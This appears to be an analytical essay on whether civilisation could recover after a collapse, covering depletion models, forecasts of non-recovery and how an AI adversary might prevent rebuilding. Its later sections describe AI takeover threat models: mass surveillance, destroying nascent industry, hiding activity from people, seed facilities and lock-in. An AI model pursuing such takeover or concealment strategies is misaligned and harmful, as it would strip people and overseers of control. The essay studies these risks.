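A commenter objected that this formula doesn't match the story about apples, because it describes a civilisation that faces the same risk repeatedly without running out of anything. The author replied that repeated setbacks were closer to the main point, but that depletion also mattered, either by making recovery hard or by slowing progress afterwards. The author had no firm view on whether recovery would be hard, and accepted a related criticism that the apple story is about the difficulty of recovering, while the argument is mostly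 about what happens after recovery.

The author models depletion with an extra assumption called friction. If scarce resources slow progress fourfold after each collapse, the second civilisation spends 480 years in danger instead of 120. For the *k*th civilisation, the exponent becomes *N* × friction^(*k*−1). The table separates the effect of starting again from the effect of depletion.

| Civilisation | Years in danger | Chance of success at 0.1% risk a year | Chance at 0.3% |
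|---|---|---|---|
| Ours, from now on | 40 | 96% | 89% |
| The next, with no depletion | 120 | 89% | 70% |
| The next, 1.4 times as slow | 170 | 84% | 60% |
| The next, 4 times as slow | 480 | 62% | 24% |
| The next, 16 times as slow | 1,920 | 15% | 0.3% |

By itself, having to repeat the dangerous period lowers the chance from 96 to 89 percent at the lower risk. Any further drop comes from friction, and the friction figures are guesses loosely inspired by how much energy different sources return for the energy invested in them. The 120-year figure is no more certain, since it comes from doubling Elon Musk's estimate of how long it would take to build a colony on Mars.

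Friction also may not grow without limit. Once people had burnt the accessible coal, every later civilisation would have to use wood, wind and water, which are renewable. Losing coal could be a severe setback, but it can happen only once. Metals and phosphorus might keep getting scarcer, though Dartnell's example of a rusted skyscraper that is still a rich ore after a thousand years suggests that this would be slow for iron.

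### How many collapses before the last one?

Every civilisation in the table has already recovered, and failure means only that it collapses again. To find the chance of permanent loss, we also need the chance that a collapse is final. If that chance is 20 percent each time, the chance of recovering from three collapses is 0.8³, or 51 percent. If depletion raised the chance of a final collapse from 20 percent to 30 and then 40, the chance of recovering from all three would be 34 percent.

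Three collapses might never happen, of course. Let *d* be the chance that a collapse is final and *c* the chance that a rebuilt civilisation collapses again instead of reaching lasting safety. After one collapse, the chance *F* that civilisation is eventually lost for good is the chance that this collapse is final, plus the chance that people recover, collapse again and face the same odds:

*F* = *d* + (1 − *d*) · *c* · *F*, so *F* = *d* / (1 − *c*(1 − *d*)).

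Suppose that *d* is 3 percent, which matches the lower end of Rodriguez's headline range for recovery. If half of rebuilt civilisations collapse again, *F* is about 6 percent. If nine in ten do, it is about 24 percent, and if all of them do, permanent loss is eventually certain. So if civilisations keep collapsing, a small chance of failing to recover can become a large one even without depletion. But this risk comes from repeated disasters and doesn't make any one of them unrecoverable, and each new collapse needs its own cause.

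### A thousand years of collapse, by hand

Blanco and colleagues simulated repeated collapse directly. While a civilisation is active, its stock of resources *R* shrinks by a fixed amount δ every year:

*R*(next year) = *R*(this year) − δ.

When the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes, the civilisation collapses, lies dormant and then restarts with part of its original stock. Blanco and colleagues ran each of their ten futures 200 times, with small random changes to most inputs, and measured the share of the 1,000 years that civilisation was active. The average share ranged from 0.38 to 1.00. The two futures that averaged exactly 1.00 could not collapse, because their depletion and disaster rates were both zero.

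The lowest score belongs to a future called Living with the Land, which has no random disasters and is simple enough to work out by hand:

1. The civilisation starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it lasts 600 ÷ 2.5 = 240 years.
2. It lies dormant for 100 years.
3. It restarts with 10 percent of the original stock, or 60 units, which last 24 years.
4. The cycle of 100 dormant years and 24 active ones then repeats. Six full cycles fit into the remaining 760 years.

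That makes 240 + (6 × 24) = 384 active years, or 38 percent of the total. The long first period raises this share. After the first collapse, civilisation is active for only 24 years in every 124, or 19 percent of the time.

Blanco and colleagues describe this as a low-impact society, but it uses up resources faster than any of the other nine. The inputs are assumptions, so the scores don't show which kind of society would actually last longest.

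Small changes to the inputs could make a big difference near certain thresholds. The table applies the most favourable value tested for each input to Living with the Land, one at a time.

| Change | Active share of 1,000 years |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| Restore 80% of the stock instead of 10% | 70% |
| Lie dormant for 5 years instead of 100 | 87% |
| Use 0.1 units a year instead of 2.5 | 100% |

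Slowing depletion has the largest effect here, which fits the general ranking of depletion and the restored stock above all other factors. But shortening the dormant period helps this civilisation more than enlarging the restored stock, so the ranking doesn't hold for every future. It also fails for Sword of Damocles, a high-tech future with a 0.5 percent chance of disaster every year. However carefully that civilisation uses its resources, its chance of avoiding disaster for 1,000 years is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1 percent.

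The simulation can't test the fruit-picking argument, because every restart begins with the same share of the *original* stock, which makes the sixth restart as easy as the first. If each restart instead began with 10 percent of what the previous civilisation had, the active periods in Living with the Land would last 240 years, then 24, then 2.4, and so on. They would add up to less than 267 years even if the cycle went on forever. Changing this one assumption turns endless recovery into permanent failure, so the original result is no evidence that civilisations always recover.

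### Damage that heals and damage that doesn't

*The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues, 2026) allows for permanent loss. HANDY, short for Human and Nature Dynamics, tracks a population, the renewable resources it harvests, its stored goods and a stock of non-renewable resources that can only shrink. In the model, any population that settles at a steady size has used up the non-renewable stock and lives on renewable resources alone. For a population that is going to collapse, tripling the initial stock raises the peak and delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it.

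They then let people damage nature's capacity to renew itself, which starts at 1. In one test, the damage heals when the population falls, and the population eventually recovers, even if healing is delayed. When the same damage is permanent, the population dies out.

In the model, permanent damage does not always cause collapse, so the abstract goes too far in concluding that it "inevitably precipitates population collapse". A steady population is possible only if nature's capacity is greater than *h* − *B*, where *h* measures how intensively people harvest and *B* is how much each person consumes. In the test just described, *h* is 1.9 and *B* is 1, so capacity must stay above 0.9, and permanently losing a little over a tenth of it is fatal. In another of the paper's examples, *h* is 1 and *B* is 0.6, so the population could lose more than half of nature's capacity and still reach a steady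 size.

People can also change how they harvest. If the first population reduced *h* from 1.9 to 1.3, it would need a capacity of only 0.3. Badoual and colleagues found that late changes like this sometimes prevented extinction, though in one run people also had to consume less. The units are abstract, and a population can survive without its industry recovering. But people can still adjust to permanent damage unless too little remains to support any way of living.

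## What chance of permanent non-recovery do researchers estimate?

A model like HANDY can show how much permanent damage a population could survive, but not how likely that damage is. No global industrial civilisation has ever collapsed, so estimates of the odds rest on judgement. These estimates are also hard to compare. According to the essay *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, few writers have studied what follows a catastrophe short of extinction, and those who have rarely define recovery.

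Most published figures give the chance that a catastrophe will happen *and* be final. The uniqueness claim is about the chance that it is final once it has happened:

P(final | catastrophe) = P(final catastrophe) / P(catastrophe).

If a huge nuclear war has a 4 percent chance of happening, and a huge nuclear war that permanently ends civilisation has a 0.1 percent chance, then 1 in 40 such wars would permanently end civilisation. This calculation is valid only if both estimates come from the same people and the 4 percent includes every war counted in the 0.1 percent.

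### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord gave his best guesses for the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next 100 years:

| Cause | Chance in 100 years |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| All causes, including some not listed here | 1 in 6 |

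"Other environmental damage" includes running out of critical resources, so it would cover a loss of fuel. Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* calls that range surprisingly narrow for such an uncertain subject. It adds that Ord never says exactly what "unaligned AI" covers, so the term may or may not include an AI that faithfully serves a dictator.

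Even if the nuclear figure were three times too low and the AI figure three times too high, AI would still be about 11 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. That could be because AI catastrophes are more likely to happen, more likely to be permanent, or both. Ord said in *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, that he had kept the nuclear figure low partly because he knew of no "solid story about how it could permanently end civilisation". So his figure is low because he doubts that the damage would be permanent, as well as that a war will happen.

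In the same talk, Ord described how the risks had changed but gave no new numbers. He had rounded most of his original estimates to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed by that much. He thought climate risk had fallen, because emissions were no longer heading for the worst scenarios and scientists had become more confident that the climate was not extremely sensitive to carbon dioxide. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. Larger arsenals could also weaken his reason for thinking that civilisation would recover from a nuclear war.

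He found the picture for AI mixed, partly because the leading systems were language models that did not inherently pursue goals. In the November 2025 interview *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, he said further training had made them behave more like agents again, and he called the risk "certainly less speculative now".

### When extinction stands in for non-recovery

Ord's 1 in 6 estimate covers unrecoverable collapse and dystopia as well as human extinction, but people often quote it as the chance of extinction. The headline of *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) both make this mistake. *Extinction of the human species* likewise cites his 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics while discussing full extinction.

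Mixing the outcomes in this way hides the cases that matter most for the uniqueness claim, in which people survive and civilisation never returns.

Some surveys deliberately combine the outcomes. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who chose to attend a talk on the subject at Harvard gave a median of about 50 percent when asked a slightly reworded version of the question. Neither result separates people who expect everyone to die from people who expect survivors to live under an AI's control.

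Jhrosenberg, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a definition under which an unrecoverable collapse keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year (about 1 percent of its 2022 size), or the population below 1 million, for at least a million years. The definition is clear, but forecasters won't live long enough to check their forecasts against it.

### The persuasion tournament

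The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best source for separating how likely a catastrophe is from how bad it would be. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people, a mix of experts and "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate short-range predictions. Participants made forecasts, argued in teams and revised their answers.

In these forecasts, a catastrophe means the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction means a population below 5,000. Hadshar and the Institute report the AI forecasts. The last column here shows the median chance of extinction divided by the median chance of catastrophe.

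| Cause and group | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction, given a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Nuclear, experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI, experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Pathogens, superforecasters | 1.8% | 0.012% | 0.7% |

Dividing one median by another gives only a rough answer, because the person in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. For example, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports median expert estimates of 20 percent for catastrophe from any cause and 6 percent for extinction. Dividing them implies that 30 percent of catastrophes end in extinction, which is higher than the experts' figure for either AI or nuclear weapons.

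On AI, experts and superforecasters disagreed mainly about how likely a catastrophe was. Experts thought one nearly six times as likely as superforecasters did, but only 1.4 times as likely to cause extinction if it happened. On nuclear weapons, the two groups disagreed more about whether a catastrophe would cause extinction. Experts thought a catastrophe twice as likely, and nearly four times as likely to cause extinction if it happened. The Institute suspects that the nuclear dispute was mostly about nuclear winter. Some participants expected even a war between India and Pakistan to cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global war would.

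Forecasters also had to predict one another's answers, and those who did this best gave lower risk estimates. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median estimates for AI were 1.82 percent for catastrophe and 0.088 percent for extinction. The extinction estimate is therefore about 5 percent of the catastrophe estimate, instead of 18 percent. It is unknown whether people who are better at predicting other forecasters' answers are also better at predicting what will happen by 2100.

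These figures are closer to a minimum for the chance of non-recovery than to an estimate of it, because they leave out some outcomes in which humanity never recovers. A million people who lived by foraging for the rest of the species' existence would count as survivors, as would a dwindling population that died out in 2300. The table also excludes an AI takeover that killed less than a tenth of humanity.

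The starting point is also milder than a collapse, since a war could kill 10 percent of humanity and leave many states intact. To use a made-up number, if only a quarter of the nuclear catastrophes caused a collapse, and every extinction came from that quarter, the chance of extinction after a collapse would be about 7 percent by the superforecasters' medians and 28 percent by the experts'. The AI figures would presumably also be higher if they started from a completed AI takeover.

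Dividing Ord's chance of a permanent catastrophe by the tournament superforecasters' chance of a catastrophe does not give a reliable chance of non-recovery. For nuclear war, the result is a plausible 2.5 percent (0.1 percent divided by 4 percent), but for AI it is an impossible 470 percent (10 percent divided by 2.13 percent). Ord thinks AI is far more dangerous than the superforecasters do, and his definition includes takeovers that kill few people.

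Other forecasts can't be converted into a chance of permanent non-recovery. In a 2024 study described in PR Newswire's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at 5 percent, and superforecasters put it at 1 percent. The study defined a catastrophe as any event that killed more than 10 million people, about a tenth of a percent of humanity, and did not estimate how many such events would permanently prevent recovery.

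*Superforecasting Long-Term Risks and Climate Change* gives a 1 percent chance that climate change will be a necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, cause of human extinction by 2100. The tournament's superforecasters gave 1 percent for extinction from all causes combined. Both estimates could be right only if nearly all of the extinction risk depended on climate change, which seems unlikely.

### Forecasts of what follows a catastrophe

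Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, estimated in its *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) that a nuclear catastrophe, if one occurred, would have a 5 percent chance of reducing the population by 95 percent or more. They put the chance at 1 percent for a climate disaster.

The AI figure has been much less stable. It was 68 percent on the question Tamay wrote, when 226 people had made forecasts. Metaculus later showed 45 percent, with only 15 more forecasters, and 22 percent by August 2025. By these forecasts, an AI catastrophe was at first about 14 times as likely as a nuclear one to wipe out nearly everyone, and later about four times as likely.

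Losing 95 percent of today's population would still leave about 400 million people, so near-extinction in this sense is far from permanent collapse. In October 2025, Metaculus users forecasting on *If the human population declines to fewer than 100 million* (2020) gave a 22 percent chance that humanity would go extinct within 20 years if its population fell below 400 million by 2100. That looks very high beside Luisa Rodriguez's view that the number of survivors would have to fall to 80,000 or fewer before extinction became more likely than not. The forecasters may have assumed that whatever killed the first 95 percent would still be killing people.

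In June 2026, users of Metaculus' *Will human population size recover to 5 billion by 3000CE* gave a 60.6 percent chance that the population would be back above 5 billion by the year 3000 if extinction did not follow within those 20 years. Multiplying by the 78 percent chance of avoiding early extinction gives 47 percent. The remaining 53 percent includes outcomes other than permanent collapse. The world industrialised with about 1 billion people, so a society of 3 billion with power stations and steelworks would count as recovered. *Population After a Catastrophe* argues that people who did regain their old numbers would probably have very different values by then. The 60.6 percent forecast comes from 31 people and had been 75 percent eight months earlier.

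William MacAskill's case for recovery draws on history. A Happier World's summary of his chapter on collapse cites the Black Death, which killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans and about a tenth of the world's people but did little to slow technology. The global death toll was close to the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, and people recovered. But the plague left farms, tools and most governments in place, so it is weaker evidence that people would recover from a disaster that kills 95 percent of humanity or ruins the climate for farming.

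### A contest entry on AI catastrophes

The most direct comparison of recoverability comes from an entry in a 2023 essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of research on AI risk. The entrants estimated how often AI-related catastrophes would be unrecoverable, with and without a loss of human control over the AI. They worked in four steps:

1. They used Metaculus forecasts and an estimate of when human-level AI would arrive to put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 26 percent, assuming such AI by 2070.
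2. They divided these catastrophes into 16 scenarios, according to how fiercely developers competed, how quickly AI improved, whether one system dominated and whether the AI was aligned with human intentions.
3. For each scenario, they guessed what share of catastrophes would involve a loss of control. The weighted average was 35 percent.
4. They guessed how often each kind would be unrecoverable.

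| Outcome | Loss of control | Other AI-related catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable | 5.7 points | 6.0 points |
| Recoverable | 3.3 points | 10.9 points |
| Total | 9.1 points | 16.9 points |
| Share that is unrecoverable | about 63% | about 36% |

The bottom row depends on the guesses in the last two steps and on how the entrants weighted the scenarios. The 26 percent doesn't affect it, because changing that figure would raise or lower every other number by the same proportion. The entrants never put the chance of non-recovery above 55 percent for a catastrophe without loss of control, because they expected people in control of an AI to limit the damage. They allowed up to 80 percent for loss of control. The gap between 63 and 36 percent therefore comes largely from this assumption about control.

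Catastrophes without loss of control still account for slightly more of the unrecoverable outcomes, because they are nearly twice as common. The entrants urged Open Philanthropy to broaden its priorities mainly for this reason.

The 36 percent covers nuclear wars and engineered pandemics made worse by AI, but also lasting totalitarian rule by people who use AI to stay in power. Those rulers would be adversaries, so the figure does not measure the effect of passive hazards.

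The definition of "unrecoverable" used here is also fairly easy to meet. A catastrophe can qualify if it leaves all of humanity with less than an even chance of returning to its earlier level within 1,000 years. Most of Rodriguez's pessimistic range for recovery, 1,000 to 33,000 years, would therefore count as unrecoverable, even though she expects industry to return. The entrants also thought that losing 95 percent of the population would be enough for civilisation to collapse because too little easily extracted fuel remained. The amount of coal still near the surface makes that doubtful.

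A commenter doubted that pandemics designed with AI's help would need very different defences from other pandemics. The entrants disagreed, but conceded that they should have spoken to at least a few researchers and relied less on published work. They were also reassured that Metaculus forecasts implied a 12 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, close to their own 11.7 percent. That calculation used the 68 percent figure for near-extinction. With the 22 percent figure from August 2025, it would give about 4 percent, well below their estimate.

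### How large is the difference?

| Source | Outcome | After a non-AI or controlled-AI catastrophe | After an AI or loss-of-control catastrophe | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | fewer than 5,000 people | 2% (nuclear) | 18% | about 10 |
| Tournament experts | fewer than 5,000 people | 7% (nuclear) | 25% | about 4 |
| Metaculus | population falls by 95% | 5% (nuclear) | 22% | about 4 |
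| Contest entry | no recovery, loosely defined | 36% (AI-related, humans in control) | 63% | about 2 |

The agreement among all four comparisons gives some support to the claim that permanent loss is more likely after an AI catastrophe. The comparisons give less support to a sharp contrast between recoverable disasters and an unrecoverable one, because on these figures people could recover from many AI catastrophes but not from some nuclear wars.

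Older estimates for AI vary even more. Hadshar lists a 2008 survey that gave a 5 percent chance that superintelligent AI would kill a billion people and the same chance that it would cause extinction, which would imply that every disaster of that size ends in extinction. The researcher Joe Carlsmith gave about a 14 percent chance that power-seeking AI would do more than $1 trillion of damage by 2070 and a 5 percent chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe, so roughly one in three of those disasters would be permanent.

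The size of the gap depends heavily on which outcome is being estimated. Rodriguez's estimate implies that between 0.01 and 3 percent of collapses would be permanent, and the calculation about buying coal mines assumed 5 percent. Compared with the contest entry's 63 percent for loss of control, those figures would make the gap far wider than a factor of two. But Rodriguez counts a recovery that takes thousands of years as a success, while the entrants could count it as a failure, so the ratio between their figures would mostly reflect their different deadlines.

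## What does an adversary add to a hazard that already lasts?

Few of these forecasters separated the damage an AI would do while taking over from what it might do to the survivors afterwards. Only the later harm sets an adversary apart, since a war or a plague can also do enormous damage once. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts a reactor meltdown, whose damage "remains passive", with an AI that seeks power. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't actively resist the cleanup. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) draws the same contrast between AI and oil spills.

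Both comparisons assume an intact society trying to contain an accident. Survivors of a collapse could clean up very little, so how long a hazard lasts and whether they can escape it matter more to them than whether it resists cleanup.

### Four differences

| Question | Passive hazard | Competent adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Does it weaken with time? | Usually, though burnt coal never comes back | Only if it fails to repair and replace its machines |
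| Do refuges stay safe? | Some do, unless the climate or the sea changes | Only where it can't reach people or doesn't mind them |
| Does a successful workaround keep working? | Yes, while conditions stay the same | Perhaps not once it notices |
| Does progress provoke a response? | No | Yes, if progress threatens its plans |

The first two differences are matters of degree. Rock weathering takes more than 100,000 years to remove the last of the extra carbon dioxide from the air, while an AI in control of the world might break down within a decade. Refuges can also close without anyone attacking them.

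The other two are more fundamental, although some living things make the third less clear-cut. Potato blight, for example, has repeatedly overcome resistant potato varieties. It can evolve to defeat a workaround that people keep using, but it can't plan ahead for the next one. It also doesn't respond to other signs of recovery, such as a new furnace nearby.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) applies a similar distinction to emergency planning. If people lose control by accident, for example because many automated systems are reacting to one another too quickly to supervise, cutting the links between the systems should end the problem. A hostile system would adapt to each measure, and unlike soot that has fallen out of the sky, dormant copies of it might become active again once people relaxed.

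### One refuge, two obstacles

Suppose 2,000 people are farming a valley in Tasmania after a collapse. Like the hypothetical village described earlier, they can survive one failed harvest but not two in a row. Bad weather ruins 30 percent of their harvests, which causes a famine about every 14 years. They discover a mix of crops that cuts the failure rate to 10 percent and reduces famines to about one every 110 years. The neighbouring valleys copy them. Two generations later, some people have time to make charcoal and melt down scrap metal, and this progress does not make the weather worse.

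Now suppose that an AI controls the world, ignores farms and destroys anything that looks like industry. The first two generations go exactly as before, because the AI becomes a threat only when the valley builds the furnace. If rebuilding takes another 100 years and the AI has a 5 percent chance of noticing in any year (both numbers are invented), the valley's chance of finishing unnoticed is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent.

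If ten valleys worked separately, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 6 percent. But an AI that found one hidden furnace would be better at finding others. If its yearly chance of noticing a valley rose to 10 percent, a valley that started afterwards would have only a 0.003 percent chance of success.

Scattered groups help humanity survive a passive hazard because they can fail independently. An AI adversary can use one group's failure against the rest. It may also turn the groups against each other, since villagers who feared retaliation might tear down their neighbours' furnace. That fear could outlast the AI. When Rodriguez estimated recovery times, she allowed for at most a 10 percent slowdown from cultural aversion to technology, but she wasn't considering people whose ancestors were killed for building a forge.

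### The adversary in the recovery model

In the simple model of waiting and recovery, a passive hazard either lengthens the waiting time *W* or lowers the recovery rate *r*. A competent adversary could hold *r* near zero, but only while it stayed in control.

Let *q* be the yearly chance that its control ends for any reason. The end of control and the extinction of the survivors are then in a race, just as recovery and extinction were. With *m* as the extinction rate, the survivors outlast the adversary with probability *q*/(*q* + *m*), so

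P(recovery) = *q*/(*q* + *m*) × *r*/(*r* + *m*).

The average length of control is 1/*q*. This table assumes that recovery takes an average of 10,000 years once people are free to rebuild.

| Average length of control | Chance of recovery if extinction risk is 1 in 870,000 a year | Chance if it is 1 in 14,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 99% | 58% |
| 100 years | 99% | 58% |
| 10,000 years | 98% | 34% |
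| 1 million years | 46% | 0.8% |
| 100 million years | 0.9% | 0.008% |

An adversary that lasted a century would hardly change the odds. One that lasted 10,000 years would do about as much harm as a climate that prevented rebuilding for the same time. An adversary that reacts to survivors can therefore make a collapse permanent only if it also outlasts them. For survivors to have only an even chance of seeing its control end, that control would have to last an average of about 870,000 years for the sturdier population and about 14,000 years for the fragile one.

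The table uses the same extinction rate with and without an adversary. That rate is too low for the adversary case if the AI hunts people or ruins their land.

An adversary wouldn't have to stop every recovery. If it let through a fraction *s* of otherwise successful recoveries, the recovery rate would fall from *r* to *rs*, and extinction would become more likely than recovery once *rs* fell below *m*. To reach that point, the adversary would have to stop about 99 percent of recoveries in the sturdier population, but only 29 percent in the fragile one.

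### Shulman's case that a takeover would last

In the 2023 interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the podcaster Patel objected that the Taliban and the Vietcong had beaten the United States with old weapons, and asked the researcher Carl Shulman why people couldn't wear down an AI.

Shulman replied that American forces could destroy any fixed position in both wars. They failed because, within their legal and ethical limits, they couldn't stop violence by individuals. An AI might not accept those limits, and it could have enough automated attention to watch everybody through existing phones and cameras. It could use satellites and other sensors to find anyone without a phone. He concluded that an uprising would fail, and that people would have to prevent a takeover much earlier.

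The argument about phones is weaker after a collapse, when few people would have a working one. But the argument about fixed positions is even stronger for rebuilding than for guerrilla war, because a fighter can hide in a forest, while a steelworks can't move and gives off smoke, heat and light. An AI would need only the kind of military power that worked in Vietnam and Afghanistan to keep people from industrialising.

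Shulman also thought an AI might survive a war that destroyed most of its own machines. Developers constantly create and discard copies of AI systems during training, so a system might not value any one copy much. The AI could start again from a "seed", a remote facility with enough equipment to regrow an industrial economy. He called this "a very extreme technological demand". With current technology the facility would have to be very large, because making chips depends on huge supply chains. A smaller one would require technology that the AI had yet to develop.

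Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that advanced AI could preserve a detailed set of goals perfectly. This matters because an AI that kept its machines running might still change its goals. They think institutions built from such AI could pursue those goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that power could become permanently stable if star systems were much easier to defend than to attack, because whoever settled one first could keep it.

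These arguments are about what would be possible. An AI that seized power in a hurry might have confused goals or no interest in preserving them.

Shulman told Patel that democracy couldn't last a billion years if one election cycle in 50 produced a dictatorship that could lock itself in. The same reasoning applies to an AI's rule, because small risks come true if they recur often enough. If the AI's rule had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down each year, it would last 1,000 years on average, and even the fragile population would have a 93 percent chance of outlasting it. To rule for an average of a million years, the AI would have to keep the combined yearly risk from accidents, rivals and its own mistakes to one in a million.

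### Machines need repairs

Unlike caesium in the soil, an AI depends on chips and power stations that need spare parts. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to mine quartz, make chips, maintain buildings and find new sources of power. It might also need protection from geomagnetic storms, which are disturbances caused by the Sun that can damage electricity grids.

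In the 2026 discussion *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra thought it more likely than not that AI would no longer need humans within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist, gave a median of 50 years and a 10 or 20 percent chance that it would never happen.

Lee's main doubts concern robots and practical skill. A humanoid robot isn't much use if a motor in its elbow wears out every week. He also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replied that companies would profit from training AI on those skills, and that very capable systems might work out the rest by trial and error. She thought the quality of the robots' control software mattered more than their bodies.

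Survivors of a collapse would face the same problem of lost skills. An AI that wrecked the world economy before it could maintain itself would also have trouble recovering.

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to keep today's AI systems running. If so, an AI that took over now would have to preserve much of the economy and the people who work in it. Planned Obsolescence notes that such an AI might control the world while still relying on humans for important physical work. Industry would survive the takeover, so nobody would have to rebuild it, but people would have lost control over their future. Sienicki and Sienicki call this permanent disempowerment if people can never regain control. They point out that it could happen gradually, without an acute disaster, and that people might remain prosperous.

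Those workers would also have some leverage, because they could refuse to repair the power stations. Cotra worries that once an AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, it might find enough willing helpers or coerce the rest. According to Gruetzemacher, a large AI system also depends on data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. A government with an army could cut some of these off, but farmers in a remote refuge probably couldn't. An adversary's need for maintenance therefore helps the farmers mainly if its machines fail on their own.

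### How hard would it be to kill everyone?

An AI could also make recovery impossible by killing everyone. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* describes a 2025 study of this possibility by Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. They began with the hypothesis that no scenario would make AI a conclusive extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. After studying nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, they found that killing everyone would be very hard, but they couldn't rule it out.

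Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need to meet four conditions:

- it aims to cause extinction;
- it controls the physical systems that create the threat;
- it persuades people to help and hides what it is doing for long enough;
- it can keep operating without human support as society collapses.

The last condition, that the AI keep acting after the collapse began, matters most for the comparison with passive hazards, because some people would probably survive the first disaster, especially in communities that had isolated themselves. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the study found that AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own at present, though it could do considerable damage if people gave it the wrong aim and enough power.

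*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply by the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. It gives the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 percent of the country's population. An AI that gained control in a similar way could decide later whether to kill everyone, and a comment defending the reply adds that it would have billions of years to do so. The group also asks why a system much more intelligent than its critics would limit itself to the three threats RAND chose.

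One commenter defended RAND for deliberately asking a narrow question and wanted the group to name a concrete method that RAND missed. The group is right, though, that the number of deaths is a poor measure of control. Its example, the occupation of the Netherlands, lasted only five years. Other countries' armies ended it, and after a worldwide takeover there would be no other countries to help. So the example shows how easily an adversary might gain control, but doesn't settle how long it could keep it.

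### An AI that doesn't mind people

An AI might have no interest in suppressing survivors. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that if an AI held all the power and cared nothing for people, they would probably die as a by-product of its expanding industry. But he estimates that keeping them alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, so even a slight preference for human survival might be enough for the AI to do it.

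He guesses that a takeover would have about a 25 percent chance of causing extinction, with 15 of those points coming from industrial expansion by an AI indifferent to people and only about 4 from a deliberate wish to kill them. An AI with a slight preference for human survival might keep people in a shelter while its industry destroyed the rest of the living world. They would survive, but they wouldn't be free to rebuild.

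Much of the disagreement is about how likely that slight preference is. Greenblatt puts the chance at about 85 percent, while a commenter put it at no more than 10 to 15 percent. The commenter thought that developers who managed to make an AI care about people would probably also have prevented the takeover.

*John Clark Levin's Shortform* doubts that many AI takeovers would leave a large but badly reduced population. People who saw their environment collapsing would fight back, and they would either defeat the AI early or be exterminated as a threat. Levin compares this with airline accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He gives an 8 percent chance that a superintelligent AI kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 29 percent chance that it kills everyone or keeps a tiny remnant in "zoo-like conditions".

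If Levin is right, the Tasmanian valley is an unusual case, because adversaries would mostly prevent recovery by killing or confining people and would seldom spend centuries watching free villages for signs of industry. But people don't always fight to the end, and Shulman thought an AI might spare those who surrendered, which could leave a large population alive under its authority.

### When the AI fails and the damage remains

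An AI could create a passive hazard and then break down. Vermeer's team found that some industrial greenhouse gases are far more potent than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. In large enough amounts, these gases could make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people, though the team did not think an AI could cause extinction by speeding up ordinary global warming. A smaller release might leave survivors whose harvests kept failing long after the AI had stopped working.

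In the model, survivors would have to outlast the AI first and the gases second:

P(recovery) = *q*/(*q* + *m*) × exp(−*mW*) × *r*/(*r* + *m*).

Suppose that the AI's control lasts an average of 100 years and the gases prevent rebuilding for another 1,000. The fragile population's chance of recovery falls from 58 to 54 percent. Most of that drop comes from the gases that remain after the AI's control ends, and less than half a point comes from the AI's time in control.

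A working AI could prolong a hazard by replacing whatever decayed. A pollutant that loses 0.1 percent of its mass each year would never fade if the AI replaced that amount. Waste heat from an AI's factories would last as long as the factories ran, but the excess would begin to dissipate once they stopped. Two equally hot worlds could therefore have very different prospects, depending on whether machines or gases were heating them.

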